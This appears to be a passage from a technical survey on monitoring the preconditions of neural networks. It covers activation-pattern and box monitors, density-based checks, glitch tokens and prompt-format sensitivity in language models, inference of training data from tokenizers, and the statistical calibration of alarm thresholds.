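Unlike Prophecy, which needs examples of failure, other monitors need only normal data. They store what the activations looked like in training and flag any that differ.

Cheng and colleagues record which units in a layer near the output are on or off for each correctly classified training image, and store these patterns by class. In operation, the monitor checks whether a new input's pattern is among those stored for the predicted class. Exact matching is too strict, so they also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in a few units. With 40 units, allowing up to two differences means that each stored pattern matches 821 possible patterns, including itself.

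On MNIST, their network misclassified 1.19% of the images. The last column follows from that rate and the two before it.

| Differences allowed | Images flagged | Flagged images that were errors | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |

The paper recommends the last setting because the monitor then raises few alarms and nearly a third of them are genuine, though at this setting it misses five out of six errors.

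For stop signs, allowing up to three differences gave the best result, with 54.54% of alarms marking real errors. But the percentages fit a sample of 240 images, which would mean that six of 11 alarms were genuine.

The storage format, a binary decision diagram, makes lookups fast but in practice handles only about 200 units. For a larger layer, the team keeps only the units that most influence the class score. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes later detectors that don't use these diagrams and set each unit's on/off threshold from a percentile of its values.

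On/off states also don't show how strongly a unit responds. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses two bits per unit to record which of four intervals contains the unit's value. A robust version of the monitor also accepts patterns that a training input could produce after a small, bounded disturbance.

### Drawing boxes around activations

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, keep the numbers and store only their range. Their example has a hidden layer with two units. Four training inputs of one class, here called P, gave these activations:

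(0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48)

The smallest box around them runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first unit and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. Suppose a new input gives (0.53, 0.48) and the network predicts P. The second value is inside its range but the first is 0.01 too high, so the monitor flags the input. If we enlarge the box by 10% around its centre, the first range ends at 0.531 and the monitor accepts the input.

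A box, like ranges on single columns of a table, ignores relations between units and accepts corners that contain no training data. To reduce this empty space, Henzinger and colleagues cluster each class's activations and draw a box around each cluster. The monitor accepts an input if its activations lie in any box of the predicted class.

They also tried octagons, which add bounds on pairs of units. Boxes on four layers detected more novel inputs than octagons on one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. Because the number of layers differed, this isn't an even comparison of the shapes, but it does show that simple boxes on several layers can work better than a more precise shape on one. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also uses boxes rather than more complex polyhedra, because boxes are easier to store,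 build and check.

The team tested the box monitor on networks trained on some of a dataset's classes, treating the rest as novel. Checking an image took less than a millisecond. A monitor that stored on/off patterns instead of boxes took six times as long to set up on MNIST and ran out of memory on a layer of 84 units. One version of the box monitor raised no false alarms, but the researchers had also built its boxes from the test images of the known classes. This guaranteed the result, because a box monitor never rejects an input used to build it.

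### Densities and learned assertions

SelfChecker, the tool that Ahmed and colleagues compared with DeepInfer, estimates how densely the training activations fill each region of a layer's activation space, whereas a box treats every point inside it alike. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues built it for *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2021) because confidence scores had proved a poor guide to whether a prediction was correct. In one of their image classifiers, 75% of the wrong predictions had a confidence above 70%.

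For each layer and class, SelfChecker places a small bell curve on every training activation and adds the curves up to get a density. For a new input, it assigns each layer the class with the highest density at that input's activations. If the classes from at least half of the selected layers differ from the network's prediction, SelfChecker prepares an alarm. In the paper's example, a network classifies a handwritten 6 as a 1, while its three layers give 1, 6 and 6. SelfChecker then takes a second vote to find the most likely alternative class, and cancels the alarm if the result is the original prediction.

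Across ten image classifiers, SelfChecker flagged 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of right ones. Dissector, the method with the closest results, flagged 60.13% of wrong predictions but an average of 7.7% of right ones. Pinconschi and colleagues reran SelfChecker on one of the ten classifiers, where it flagged 64% of wrong predictions and 3% of right ones, close to the original 62% and 2%. SelfChecker's results are the best supported among the monitors in this section, at least for errors on familiar kinds of images. Preparing it for the classifier in the rerun took 32 minutes and about 40 gigabytes of memory, compared with two minutes and four gigabytes for Prophecy.

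SelfChecker also discards units that hardly vary in training, on the grounds that they add little to the density estimate. But the theory behind conformance constraints suggests that these units are often the best at revealing a change.

A neural network can also learn what normal activations look like. *Data Sanity Check for Deep Learning Systems via Learnt Assertions* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents SaneDL, which attaches autoencoders to several layers and trains them to reconstruct normal activations. Each autoencoder acts as an assertion, a check that must pass before the program continues. The assertion fails if the reconstruction error is more than a chosen multiple of the training average, usually between two and four. An input must pass every assertion.

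| Normal inputs | Invalid inputs | Network | Invalid inputs flagged | Normal inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of clothing | Handwritten digits | LeNet | 99.2% | 1.6% |
| Pictures of clothing | Handwritten digits | AlexNet | 99.8% | 2.2% |
| Traffic signs | Company logos | AlexNet | 94.5% | 10.0% |
| Traffic signs | Company logos | VGG16 | 92.7% | 8.0% |

The first two rows describe an easy task because digits look nothing like clothing. The false-alarm rate is about five times as high for logos and traffic signs, which look more alike. Lu and colleagues did not test whether the assertions catch errors on normal inputs.

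### Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring

The original box monitor only accepts or rejects an input. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) replace this output with a score, BBAS, that measures how far the input falls outside the box. One version counts the activations outside their ranges, and another adds up their distances from those ranges. In the example above, (0.53, 0.48) has a count of 1 and a distance of 0.01. The point (0.20, 0.40) is outside both ranges, so its count is 2 and its distance is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. When a class has several boxes, BBAS uses the lowest score.

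BBAS also covers convolutional layers, which apply the same filter at every position in an image. Separate ranges for each position would make the check sensitive to where an object appears, so BBAS records only the smallest response, the largest response and the share of positive responses for each filter. To keep the clustering manageable, it forms clusters from those shares alone, then draws the boxes using all the measurements.

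An "aggregated" version computes a score for every class, not only the predicted one, and averages them, weighted by the network's class probabilities. This helps when the network gives several classes similar probabilities.

The team tested BBAS on OpenOOD, a public benchmark for detecting out-of-distribution images. "Far" images differ strongly from the training data, as digits or textures do for a network trained on photographs of objects. "Near" images are similar photographs of other classes. The table gives the AUC in percent, with out-of-distribution images as the positive cases. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training activations, SCALE rescales activations before computing a score, and the method in the last column uses only the network's highest class probability.

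| Training data and test | BBAS, aggregated distance | KNN | SCALE | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, far | 95.1 | 93.0 | 86.4 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 87.6 | 82.4 | 81.4 | 77.8 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 95.1 | 93.2 | 94.0 | 90.1 |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 95.1 | 90.2 | 96.5 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10, near | 90.8 | 90.6 | 84.8 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.3 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.3 |
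| ImageNet-200, near | 84.1 | 81.6 | 84.8 | 83.3 |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 77.9 | 71.1 | 81.4 | 76.0 |

On far images, BBAS beats every other method in the paper on three of the four datasets. On near images, it leads only on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it does no better than the highest probability, which requires no boxes. Part of its strength on the larger datasets comes from those probabilities. Without the averaging, its AUC on far images for ImageNet-1K drops from 95.1 to 91.2.

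A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the out-of-distribution images, the same version of BBAS flags 18% of familiar images on the far test for CIFAR-10 and 68% on the near test for ImageNet-1K.

BBAS did relatively better on near images with two transformers. Its best version scored 82.3 with ViT and 83.0 with Swin, compared with 80.1 and 79.0 for the best rivals. On far images, the VIM method stayed slightly ahead with both transformers.

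### Choosing the layer, the clusters and the margin

The best choice of layers depends on which inputs the monitor should detect. In the BBAS experiments on CIFAR-100, using three convolutional layers as well as the layer before the output raised the AUC from 83.5 to 90.0 for far images but lowered it from 79.6 to 77.1 for near images. Earlier layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which distinguish a digit from a photograph but not one kind of animal from another. The 6.5-point gain on far images is larger than most of the gaps between BBAS and its rivals, although Yahiaoui and colleagues write that their settings have little effect on the results.

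Henzinger and colleagues' monitor accepts an input only if it passes the check at every monitored layer, so adding a layer can add alarms but never remove one. Monitoring several layers together caught more novel digits than any single layer when the network was trained on only a few of the digits, but the last hidden layer was nearly enough when it was trained on most of them. SelfChecker chooses layers separately for each class by trying every combination on validation data. There are 255 combinations for eight layers and over a million for twenty, so some will do well on the validation data by chance.

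Using more clusters makes the boxes tighter, but each box is based on fewer examples. If a cluster has n training inputs, a new input from the same source falls outside their range for a given unit with probability 2/(n + 1). With 84 independent units and 1,000 inputs, it falls outside at least one range about 16% of the time. Dividing the class into four clusters of 250 raises that to about 49%. Real units are correlated, so the true rates are lower, but they also rise as clusters get smaller.

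BBAS sets the number of clusters for each class to the square root of its number of training images, which gives about 70 clusters for 5,000 images. More clusters improved its results on CIFAR-10 but slightly worsened the near results on CIFAR-100, where each class has fewer images. The BBAS score also reduces the problem in the calculation, because one activation just outside its range adds little to the score.

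A wider margin reduces false alarms. With five known digits, Henzinger and colleagues found that enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms on MNIST. They got this value from the test results, so an engineer would have to calibrate the margin on separate data. For traffic signs, which had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, they used fewer clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

### Novel inputs with familiar activations

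No margin helps the monitor detect a novel input whose activations fall inside a known class's box. Henzinger and colleagues show this with a network trained on two digits and given a third. In a plot of two of its units, three images of the unknown digit lie inside a box for one of the known classes. If they also lie inside that box for the remaining units, the monitor rejects them only when the network predicts the other class.

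This happens because a classifier keeps the information that separates its training classes and can discard everything else. In the small network from the start of this section, the input (1, −1) gives A = 2 and B = 0. So does (−99, −101), because x₁ − x₂ is again 2 and x₁ + x₂ is negative. All later activations are then identical too, so a monitor based on the units' outputs cannot distinguish the two inputs, whichever layer it uses and whatever the shape of the region it accepts.

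BBAS uses the values before ReLU, so in the first layer it would record −200 instead of 0 for unit B. ReLU then turns the −200 into 0, so the difference is lost from the second layer on. BBAS also rescales some measurements to a fixed length, which hides changes that affect only their overall size.

Accepting (−99, −101) is correct if the true class depends only on x₁ − x₂. If it depends on anything else, the activations lack information needed to classify the input, and the monitor can't recover it because it reads the same activations. A range check on the raw value of x₁ would flag the input. Henzinger and colleagues suggest running a second kind of detector in parallel for such cases, which helps most if it does not depend on those activations.

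## Preconditions of large language models

A large language model predicts how a text continues. It receives the text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single bytes, each numbered in a fixed vocabulary. Conformance constraints and box monitors start from a record of normal inputs, but outsiders rarely have such a record for a language model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, those open-weight models were trained on a text-only dataset of trillions of tokens, with a focus on STEM subjects, coding and general knowledge. *Motif 3* (2026) gives more detail about another model, naming the public collections that supplied about 70% of its 12.5 trillion training tokens, but the list of sources is incomplete.

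Even the full training data would not show which inputs are familiar to a model. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, so there are about 10⁵³ possible sequences of ten tokens. Almost every paragraph a user types is new to the model, and the model handles most of them well. A rule that accepts only text from the training data would reject nearly everything, as it did for the largest model classes. A schema doesn't help either, because any string is a legal input. The conditions researchers have found mostly concern single tokens and the form and length of the prompt.

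### Tokens that training hardly touched

Developers usually fix the vocabulary before they train the model, using byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single bytes, merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. A string that is common in the sample but rare in the model's training data gets a token that the model hardly learns to use. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". BPE also leaves intermediate pieces in the vocabulary. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has a token for "rastructure", which normally appears only as a step towards "Infrastructure".

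Some tokens are called glitch tokens because they can trigger garbled or unrelated output. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) look for them in the embedding matrix, which has one row of learned numbers for each token.

1. They set aside tokens that no text can produce. To find these, they turn each token into text and check whether the tokenizer turns that text back into the same token. They also set aside pieces of characters.
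2. They score the remaining rows for signs of missing training.
3. They take the most suspicious 2% and give the model repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. If the token's probability stays below 1% on every prompt, they count it as under-trained.

The score in step 2 depends on the model's design. In most models, the input embeddings have their own matrix, and a row changes only when its token appears in the training text, except that weight decay shrinks every row slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, each step multiplies an unused row by 0.99997, which leaves 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps. A very short row therefore suggests that its token never appeared in training.

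Other models use one matrix for both input and output. In these models, every training step changes every row, because the model learns to give low scores to tokens that do not come next. The rows of unused tokens drift in a common direction, so Land and Bartolo average the rows of some tokens known to be unused and rank the other tokens by how closely their rows point in the direction of that average.

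On OLMo, a model with public training data, the method's scores closely followed how often each token occurred in training. When all 49,575 eligible tokens were put through the prompting test, 191 failed. Testing only the top-ranked 2% found 175 of them, or 92%.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed as under-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
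| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

GPT-NeoX and OLMo share a tokenizer, but only GPT-NeoX was trained on the same dataset as the tokenizer, which probably explains most of the difference between 10 and 178. For Qwen1.5, 83% of the tested tokens failed, so the 2% limit almost certainly left other failing tokens undiscovered.

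#### Current models

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested every token in ten models. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any task. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) had used a similar definition and found 7,895 such tokens.

| Model | Vocabulary | Failed any test | Failed to repeat the token |
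|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 11.9% | 6.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 13.8% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 18.4% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 17.2% | 9.1% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 32,000 | 19.5% | 9.6% |

These shares are far above the 0.1–1% that Land and Bartolo typically found, mostly because Tang and colleagues' test is broader. A model can fail to count the letters in a well-trained token because it receives a number instead of the letters. Even for repetition, they require an exact match on one attempt, whereas Land and Bartolo count only tokens that the model can hardly produce.

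An experiment by Tang and colleagues gives stronger evidence that these tokens do harm. They replaced each glitch token with shorter tokens that spell the same text, so only the model's input numbers changed. They tested five models on question answering, exact copying and the completion of code identifiers, using 2,000 sampled glitch tokens per model. The replacement raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. One model, asked about the icon library "fortawesome", described a fort-building game but answered correctly after the replacement. When the team put glitch tokens into harmful requests, the replacement also cut the share of unsafe responses from 23.4% to 6.1%.

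This precondition is easy to monitor, since a program can look up each token in a list of glitch tokens. But the list applies to only one version of a model, so developers must rebuild it after fine-tuning. Removing glitch tokens from the tokenizer works less well. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merge that creates "rastructure", the tokenizer could no longer build "Infrastructure" either. Deleting all such merges on Qwen3.8 raised the share of glitch tokens from 11.9% to 12.7%.

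Outsiders can run the repetition test on closed models too. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that 46.6% of the tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary with more than two Chinese characters come from pornography, gambling advertisements and similar material. GPT-4.1, which has the same vocabulary, correctly repeated 96.7% of normal Chinese tokens but only 51.7% of the tokens from this material. GPT-4 Turbo correctly repeated all of the strings from this material. Its vocabulary lacks these tokens, so it receives the same strings in smaller pieces.

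### The expected form of a prompt

Many models are trained on texts that each begin with a special start token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) measured the effect of removing this token, using models of about 120 million parameters. A model trained with the token had a validation loss of 2.69 when the token was present and 7.56 when it was missing. A model trained without the token had a loss of 2.70 on text without it.

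The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to that loss. Here it rose from about 15 to about 1,900, so the model became roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,900 equally likely tokens instead of 15.

The paper explains this through attention, the step in which each position takes a weighted average of earlier positions. The weights must add up to one, so a part of the network must assign its full weight even when it has nothing to add. In that case, the model learns to put the weight on the start token, which contributes very little to the average. If that token is missing, positions mix more than they should.

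Language models have no common convention for start tokens. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2's tokenizer adds one automatically, Pythia's has one but does not add it, and Qwen3.5's has none. Models work about equally well whether they are trained with or without the token. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), a model trained with it scored 59.1% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, and one trained without it scored 59.0%. The condition to check is therefore that the input matches the format used to train that particular model.

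#### Templates and conversational context

Chat models also expect a template, a set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Leaving it out doesn't always change an experiment's conclusion. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) tested two Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model on the same 320 cases, both as raw text and with the template. Hiding an outdated statement in the model's stored context helped with both formats. With the template, accuracy was 5 to 13 points higher when that statement was hidden than when an unrelated passage of the same length was hidden.

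Even with a correct template, a model may also need a sign that the text comes from a person in a conversation. *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (2026), a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, describes sending Anthropic's model only three unspaced dashes, which mark a dividing line in a common text format. With no system prompt (the developer's opening instructions), the model wrote a whole document in 7 to 10 of 12 trials, apparently treating the dashes as the start of one. With the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it still wrote a document in 9 of 12 trials. When the system prompt described a user and a chat, the model asked what the user wanted in all 24 trials. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be chance.

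#### Wording and layout

Changing a prompt without changing its meaning can also affect accuracy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes an early study in which Sclar and colleagues gave models the same worked examples with different spacing, capitals and separators. Accuracy varied by up to 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, the largest spread was 56 points but the median was only 6.4, so these maximums describe extreme cases. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models trained to follow instructions do worse on valid phrasings absent from that training, which is closer to a data precondition.

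Later work confirms the effect but finds that it varies a great deal between models. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between examples moved accuracy by 30 points. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) covers four models, seven tasks and 140,000 responses, and finds sharp differences in sensitivity. Much of the accuracy difference depended on whether the scoring program could extract the answer from the response. A model can therefore appear to fail on a format when it has written a correct answer in a form the program doesn't recognize.

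*A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) asked models to calculate flows in an electrical network using four prompt formats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 5% of the right value in 37–38% of cases with each format. The paper calls it insensitive to format, though its mean error ranged from 0.52 to 0.81 across formats. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the format that did best on 50 cases had a mean error of 0.70 on 100 new cases, while the best format on those cases had 0.40. A format that does best in a small test may have done so by chance.

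#### Length

Length is the simplest of these conditions to check, because a program only has to count tokens. Many models represent position by rotating pairs of numbers in the attention calculation by an angle proportional to the distance between two tokens. With Llama 2's settings, the slowest pair turns by 0.0066 degrees per token, or 27 degrees over the model's training length of 4,096 tokens. An input twice that long produces angles of up to 54 degrees in that pair, but training included none above 27. Developers can raise the limit by rescaling the angles or continuing training on longer texts, so it differs between models and can only be found by testing accuracy on long inputs.

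An ordinary evaluation score does not reveal the length of text a model was trained on. In the start-token experiments, small models trained on 128-token texts hardly concentrated attention on the first token, while those trained on longer texts did so strongly, yet their validation losses were similar. Results from format tests may not hold for long prompts. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) points out that two influential format studies never varied length alongside format.

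### What tokenizers and weights reveal about the training data

Researchers can recover some properties of unpublished training data from files that developers do release. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the order of merges in a byte-pair encoding (BPE) tokenizer. Each merge joined the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens at that point, so the order contains information about the text used to train the tokenizer.

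Suppose a tokenizer learned from a mixture of English and German, where *a* is the share of English. The table gives invented counts for three letter pairs per 1,000 letters of each language.

| Pair | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 5 |
| e + n | 10 | 35 |
| o + n | 20 | 5 |

If the first merge is t + h, that pair must be at least as frequent in the mixture as e + n. With a as the share of English, this means 30a + 5(1 − a) ≥ 10a + 35(1 − a), which gives a ≥ 0.6. If the second merge is e + n, that pair must be at least as frequent as o + n, so 10a + 35(1 − a) ≥ 20a + 5(1 − a), which gives a ≤ 0.75. Together, the two merges put the share of English between 60% and 75%. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, which can narrow this range further.

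The method recounts the pairs after each merge, because joining t and h leaves fewer separate h's to pair with other letters. It also has to estimate the counts from sample texts, so some inequalities may contradict each other. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow any inequality to be violated and choose the shares with the lowest total violation. Because the total violation and the inequalities are linear, this is a linear programme, a standard problem that computers solve efficiently.

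In tests with known mixtures of ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 points for five kinds of English text, which share most of their vocabulary. The error for languages rose to about 1.7 points when the samples came from Wikipedia but the tokenizer had been trained on general web pages.

Applied to commercial tokenizers, the method inferred that the tokenizer's training data was 63% code for GPT-3.5, 39% non-English text for GPT-4o, and 58% code and only 4% languages other than English for the early Claude models. These figures can help decide which languages to test first, but the model's own training data may differ from the tokenizer's. For example, Hayase and colleagues found 48.5% non-English text behind the tokens that Meta added for Llama 3, while *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports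 that only 8% of that model's training tokens were multilingual. Meta probably added those tokens because the vocabulary it had borrowed from GPT-3.5 covered other languages poorly.

For the first LLaMA model, the method estimated that books made up 23.1% of the tokenizer's training data, but Meta reported 4.5% for the model's training data. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on different text, while *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists it as trained on the same data as the model. If that listing is right, the estimate was wrong by almost 19 percentage points.

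Developers could remove this source of information by withholding the merge list. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a model can run without the list, and that the vocabulary alone reveals less. Developers would also have to shuffle the token numbers, which usually follow the order of the merges. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used only these numbers to estimate that pages related to one pornographic actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data, though nobody outside OpenAI can check the estimate.

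#### Evidence in the weights

Weights reveal less precise information, and methods so far mainly deal with fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, then searches public web text for documents that would push the weights in the same direction. On a news classification task, a model trained on the selected documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random documents and 88% for the original model. The selected documents are substitutes with a similar effect, so they do not show which texts the developers used.

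*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of each subject area in a model's fine-tuning data. It blends the original and fine-tuned weights in different proportions to imitate the missing stages of training, then infers the shares from these blends. The lowest average error was 4.6 percentage points per area for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, both small, old models.

The embedding matrix can also help identify particular phrases in the training data. Finke's *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025) used the gpt-oss embeddings to pick out odd Chinese tokens and then asked GPT-5, which has nearly the same vocabulary, what they meant. Its correct answers suggest that its training data contained phrases from adult websites, though they may have come from lists of blocked words. Many of these tokens had embedding rows with unusually large norms, even though some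 were so poorly learned that the models could not explain them. One commenter objected that many factors affect the norm and that the effect of weight decay depends on undisclosed training choices. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found groups of ethically concerning words that appear to have been too common in Qwen2.5-1.5B's training data.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a language model asked to interpret another model's weights may name the right dataset from prior knowledge of popular public datasets, even if the weights did not indicate which dataset it was.

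### Scoring how unfamiliar a prompt is

Perplexity needs no training data, so it is an obvious way to detect unfamiliar prompts. Whether a high score predicts a wrong answer depends on what is wrong with the prompt. Perplexity would easily reveal a missing start token, which multiplied it by about 130 in the experiment above.

A single bad token is harder to detect from a prompt's average loss. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.5, and one of them is replaced by a glitch token with a loss of 15. The average rises only to 2.56 and perplexity from 12.2 to 13.0, well within the normal variation between prompts. Consistent with this, Tang and colleagues found that replacing glitch tokens lowered the loss on the next 32 tokens by only 3.8% on average, while accuracy in their separate tests rose by 22.6 points. Monitoring the highest loss of any token would be more sensitive,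 but it would also flag rare names and spelling mistakes.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text's wording is, so it can be low even when the text is about something the model has never learned. For example, the training data of gpt-oss end in June 2024, so the model cannot know who won a city's mayoral election in 2026. A question about that election should still have a low perplexity because it uses common words in a common order. Perplexity can also be high when a question is easy to answer, as with a badly typed question about the capital of France.

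Even across whole datasets, a model's perplexity can get worse while its accuracy improves. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* reports that a model trained on five times as much data as another had worse perplexity per byte on Wikipedia text (4.9 versus 3.8) but higher accuracy on HellaSwag (59.1% versus 49.7%). The paper attributes the worse perplexity to the choice of training text and considers perplexity an unreliable measure for such models. This comparison is between two models rather than two prompts, but it is a reason not to treat perplexity as a measure of competence.

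Some prompts cause errors because they are too predictable. *In-Context Fixation* gave Pythia models a series of examples that shared one label, followed by an item that needed a different one. Accuracy was 0% in all 15 combinations of five layouts and three model sizes, and the models gave the repeated label a probability above 0.88. Neither the wording nor the model's confidence would have revealed the problem, but a program could check whether the examples include more than one label.

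Hidden states can also provide a score. *GlitchProber* (2024) found that glitch tokens produce unusual attention patterns and activations, and trained a classifier on these to screen a vocabulary. The classifier was more accurate than earlier detectors and took 40% less time. *GlitchMiner* (2024) instead searches for tokens that make the model's next-token predictions most uncertain. Both tools judge single vocabulary entries, so their success does not show that hidden states can identify a question the model will get wrong. The mayoral question may produce much the same activations as a question the model answers correctly about an earlier election, just as the novel digits fell inside a known class's box.

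## Setting the alarm for single inputs and for batches

A monitor gives each input a score, such as the size of a constraint violation or the distance from a box of activations, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. CCSynth has a built-in threshold because each of its bounds lies four standard deviations from the mean of a projection. The number of ordinary inputs that fall outside those bounds depends on the distribution of the projections.

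If a table has 40 constraints and each projection follows a bell curve, an ordinary input has a 0.0063% chance of falling outside the bounds of any given projection. Its chance of breaking at least one of the 40 constraints is at most 40 times that, or about 0.25%, even if the projections depend on each other. An alarm on any violation would therefore flag up to about 2,500 of every million ordinary inputs.

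If the values don't follow a bell curve, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most one row in 16 breaks each constraint. Across 40 constraints, that allows an average of 2.5 violations per row, so every ordinary row could break at least one. Suppose each row records goods moving into (positive) or out of (negative) one of 40 equally busy warehouses, and each warehouse always moves its own fixed quantity, in and out equally often. Each warehouse's column is zero in 39 rows out of 40, so its nonzero values lie √40, or about 6.3, standard deviations from the column's mean, beyond the limit of four. Every row, including every training row, therefore breaks the constraint on its warehouse's column.

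### Calibrating on held-out data

Setting the threshold from data is safer. Engineers score a set of acceptable inputs that they did not use to train the model or build the monitor. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to compare a new input with this set, the conformal p-value. This is the share of all the scores, counting the new one, that are at least as high as the new one. The monitor flags the input if this share is at or below the false-alarm rate the engineers chose.

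With 999 held-out inputs and a chosen false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor flags a new input if its score is among the ten highest of all 1,000, including its own. If the new input comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%. This works for any score, whatever the distribution of its values.

Setting the threshold from held-out scores requires the held-out and new inputs to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but held-out data from summer and new inputs from winter may not be. If the held-out inputs also helped to build the monitor, their scores will be too low, and so will the threshold.

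The 1% is also an average over all the held-out sets the engineers might have collected. For one particular set of 999, the true rate usually lies between 0.5% and 1.7%. The 1% is an average over inputs too, so if all the false alarms fall on one tenth of the users, those users face a rate of 10%. With 999 held-out inputs, the engineers cannot set a rate below one in 1,000, because even an input that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of 0.001.

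### When most alarms are false

Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 inputs violate the precondition, and the monitor catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 950 true alarms and 4,950 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. The table varies one of these numbers at a time.

| Inputs that violate | Violations caught | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Flags that are right |
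|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 1,000 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 20% | 95% | 5% | 19,000 | 4,000 | 83% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% triples the share of flags that are correct, while catching every violation barely raises it. When violations are common, as they might be after a sensor fails, most of the same monitor's flags are correct.

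Such a failure also raises the number of flags, so counting flags is a simple way to test a batch. A batch of 1,000 inputs with 1% violations should produce 59 flags, give or take 15. With 20% violations, it should produce about 230.

Counting flagged inputs cannot detect a shift that leaves each input looking ordinary. Suppose the mean of one feature rises by half a standard deviation. Only 0.023% of inputs would then exceed the upper 4σ bound, and CCSynth's average violation would stay close to zero. But the mean of 100 independent inputs has a standard error of 0.1σ, so the batch mean would be about five standard errors too high.

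### Comparing a batch with the training data

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several such tests on images of digits and objects. The researchers added noise, rotated or shifted the images, removed examples of one class, or made changes designed to fool the classifier. These changes affected 10%, 50% or all of the images they targeted.

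The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of a single number, such as a pixel value or a class probability. For every value z, it finds the share of each sample at or below z, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. With K numbers to test, the researchers used the Bonferroni correction and raised an alarm only if at least one p-value was below 0.05/K.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many numbers at once by measuring whether pairs of inputs from the same sample are more alike than pairs from different samples. The test then shuffles inputs between the samples to find how large this difference gets by chance. A chi-squared test compares how often the model predicts each class on old and new inputs. Another method trains a "domain classifier" to tell old inputs from new ones, and raises an alarm if the classifier does better than chance on inputs it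 has not seen. All these tests assume independent inputs, so they could give wrong results on a batch of successive video frames.

The table gives the share of shifts each method detected, by the number of new images.

| Test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS on the model's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
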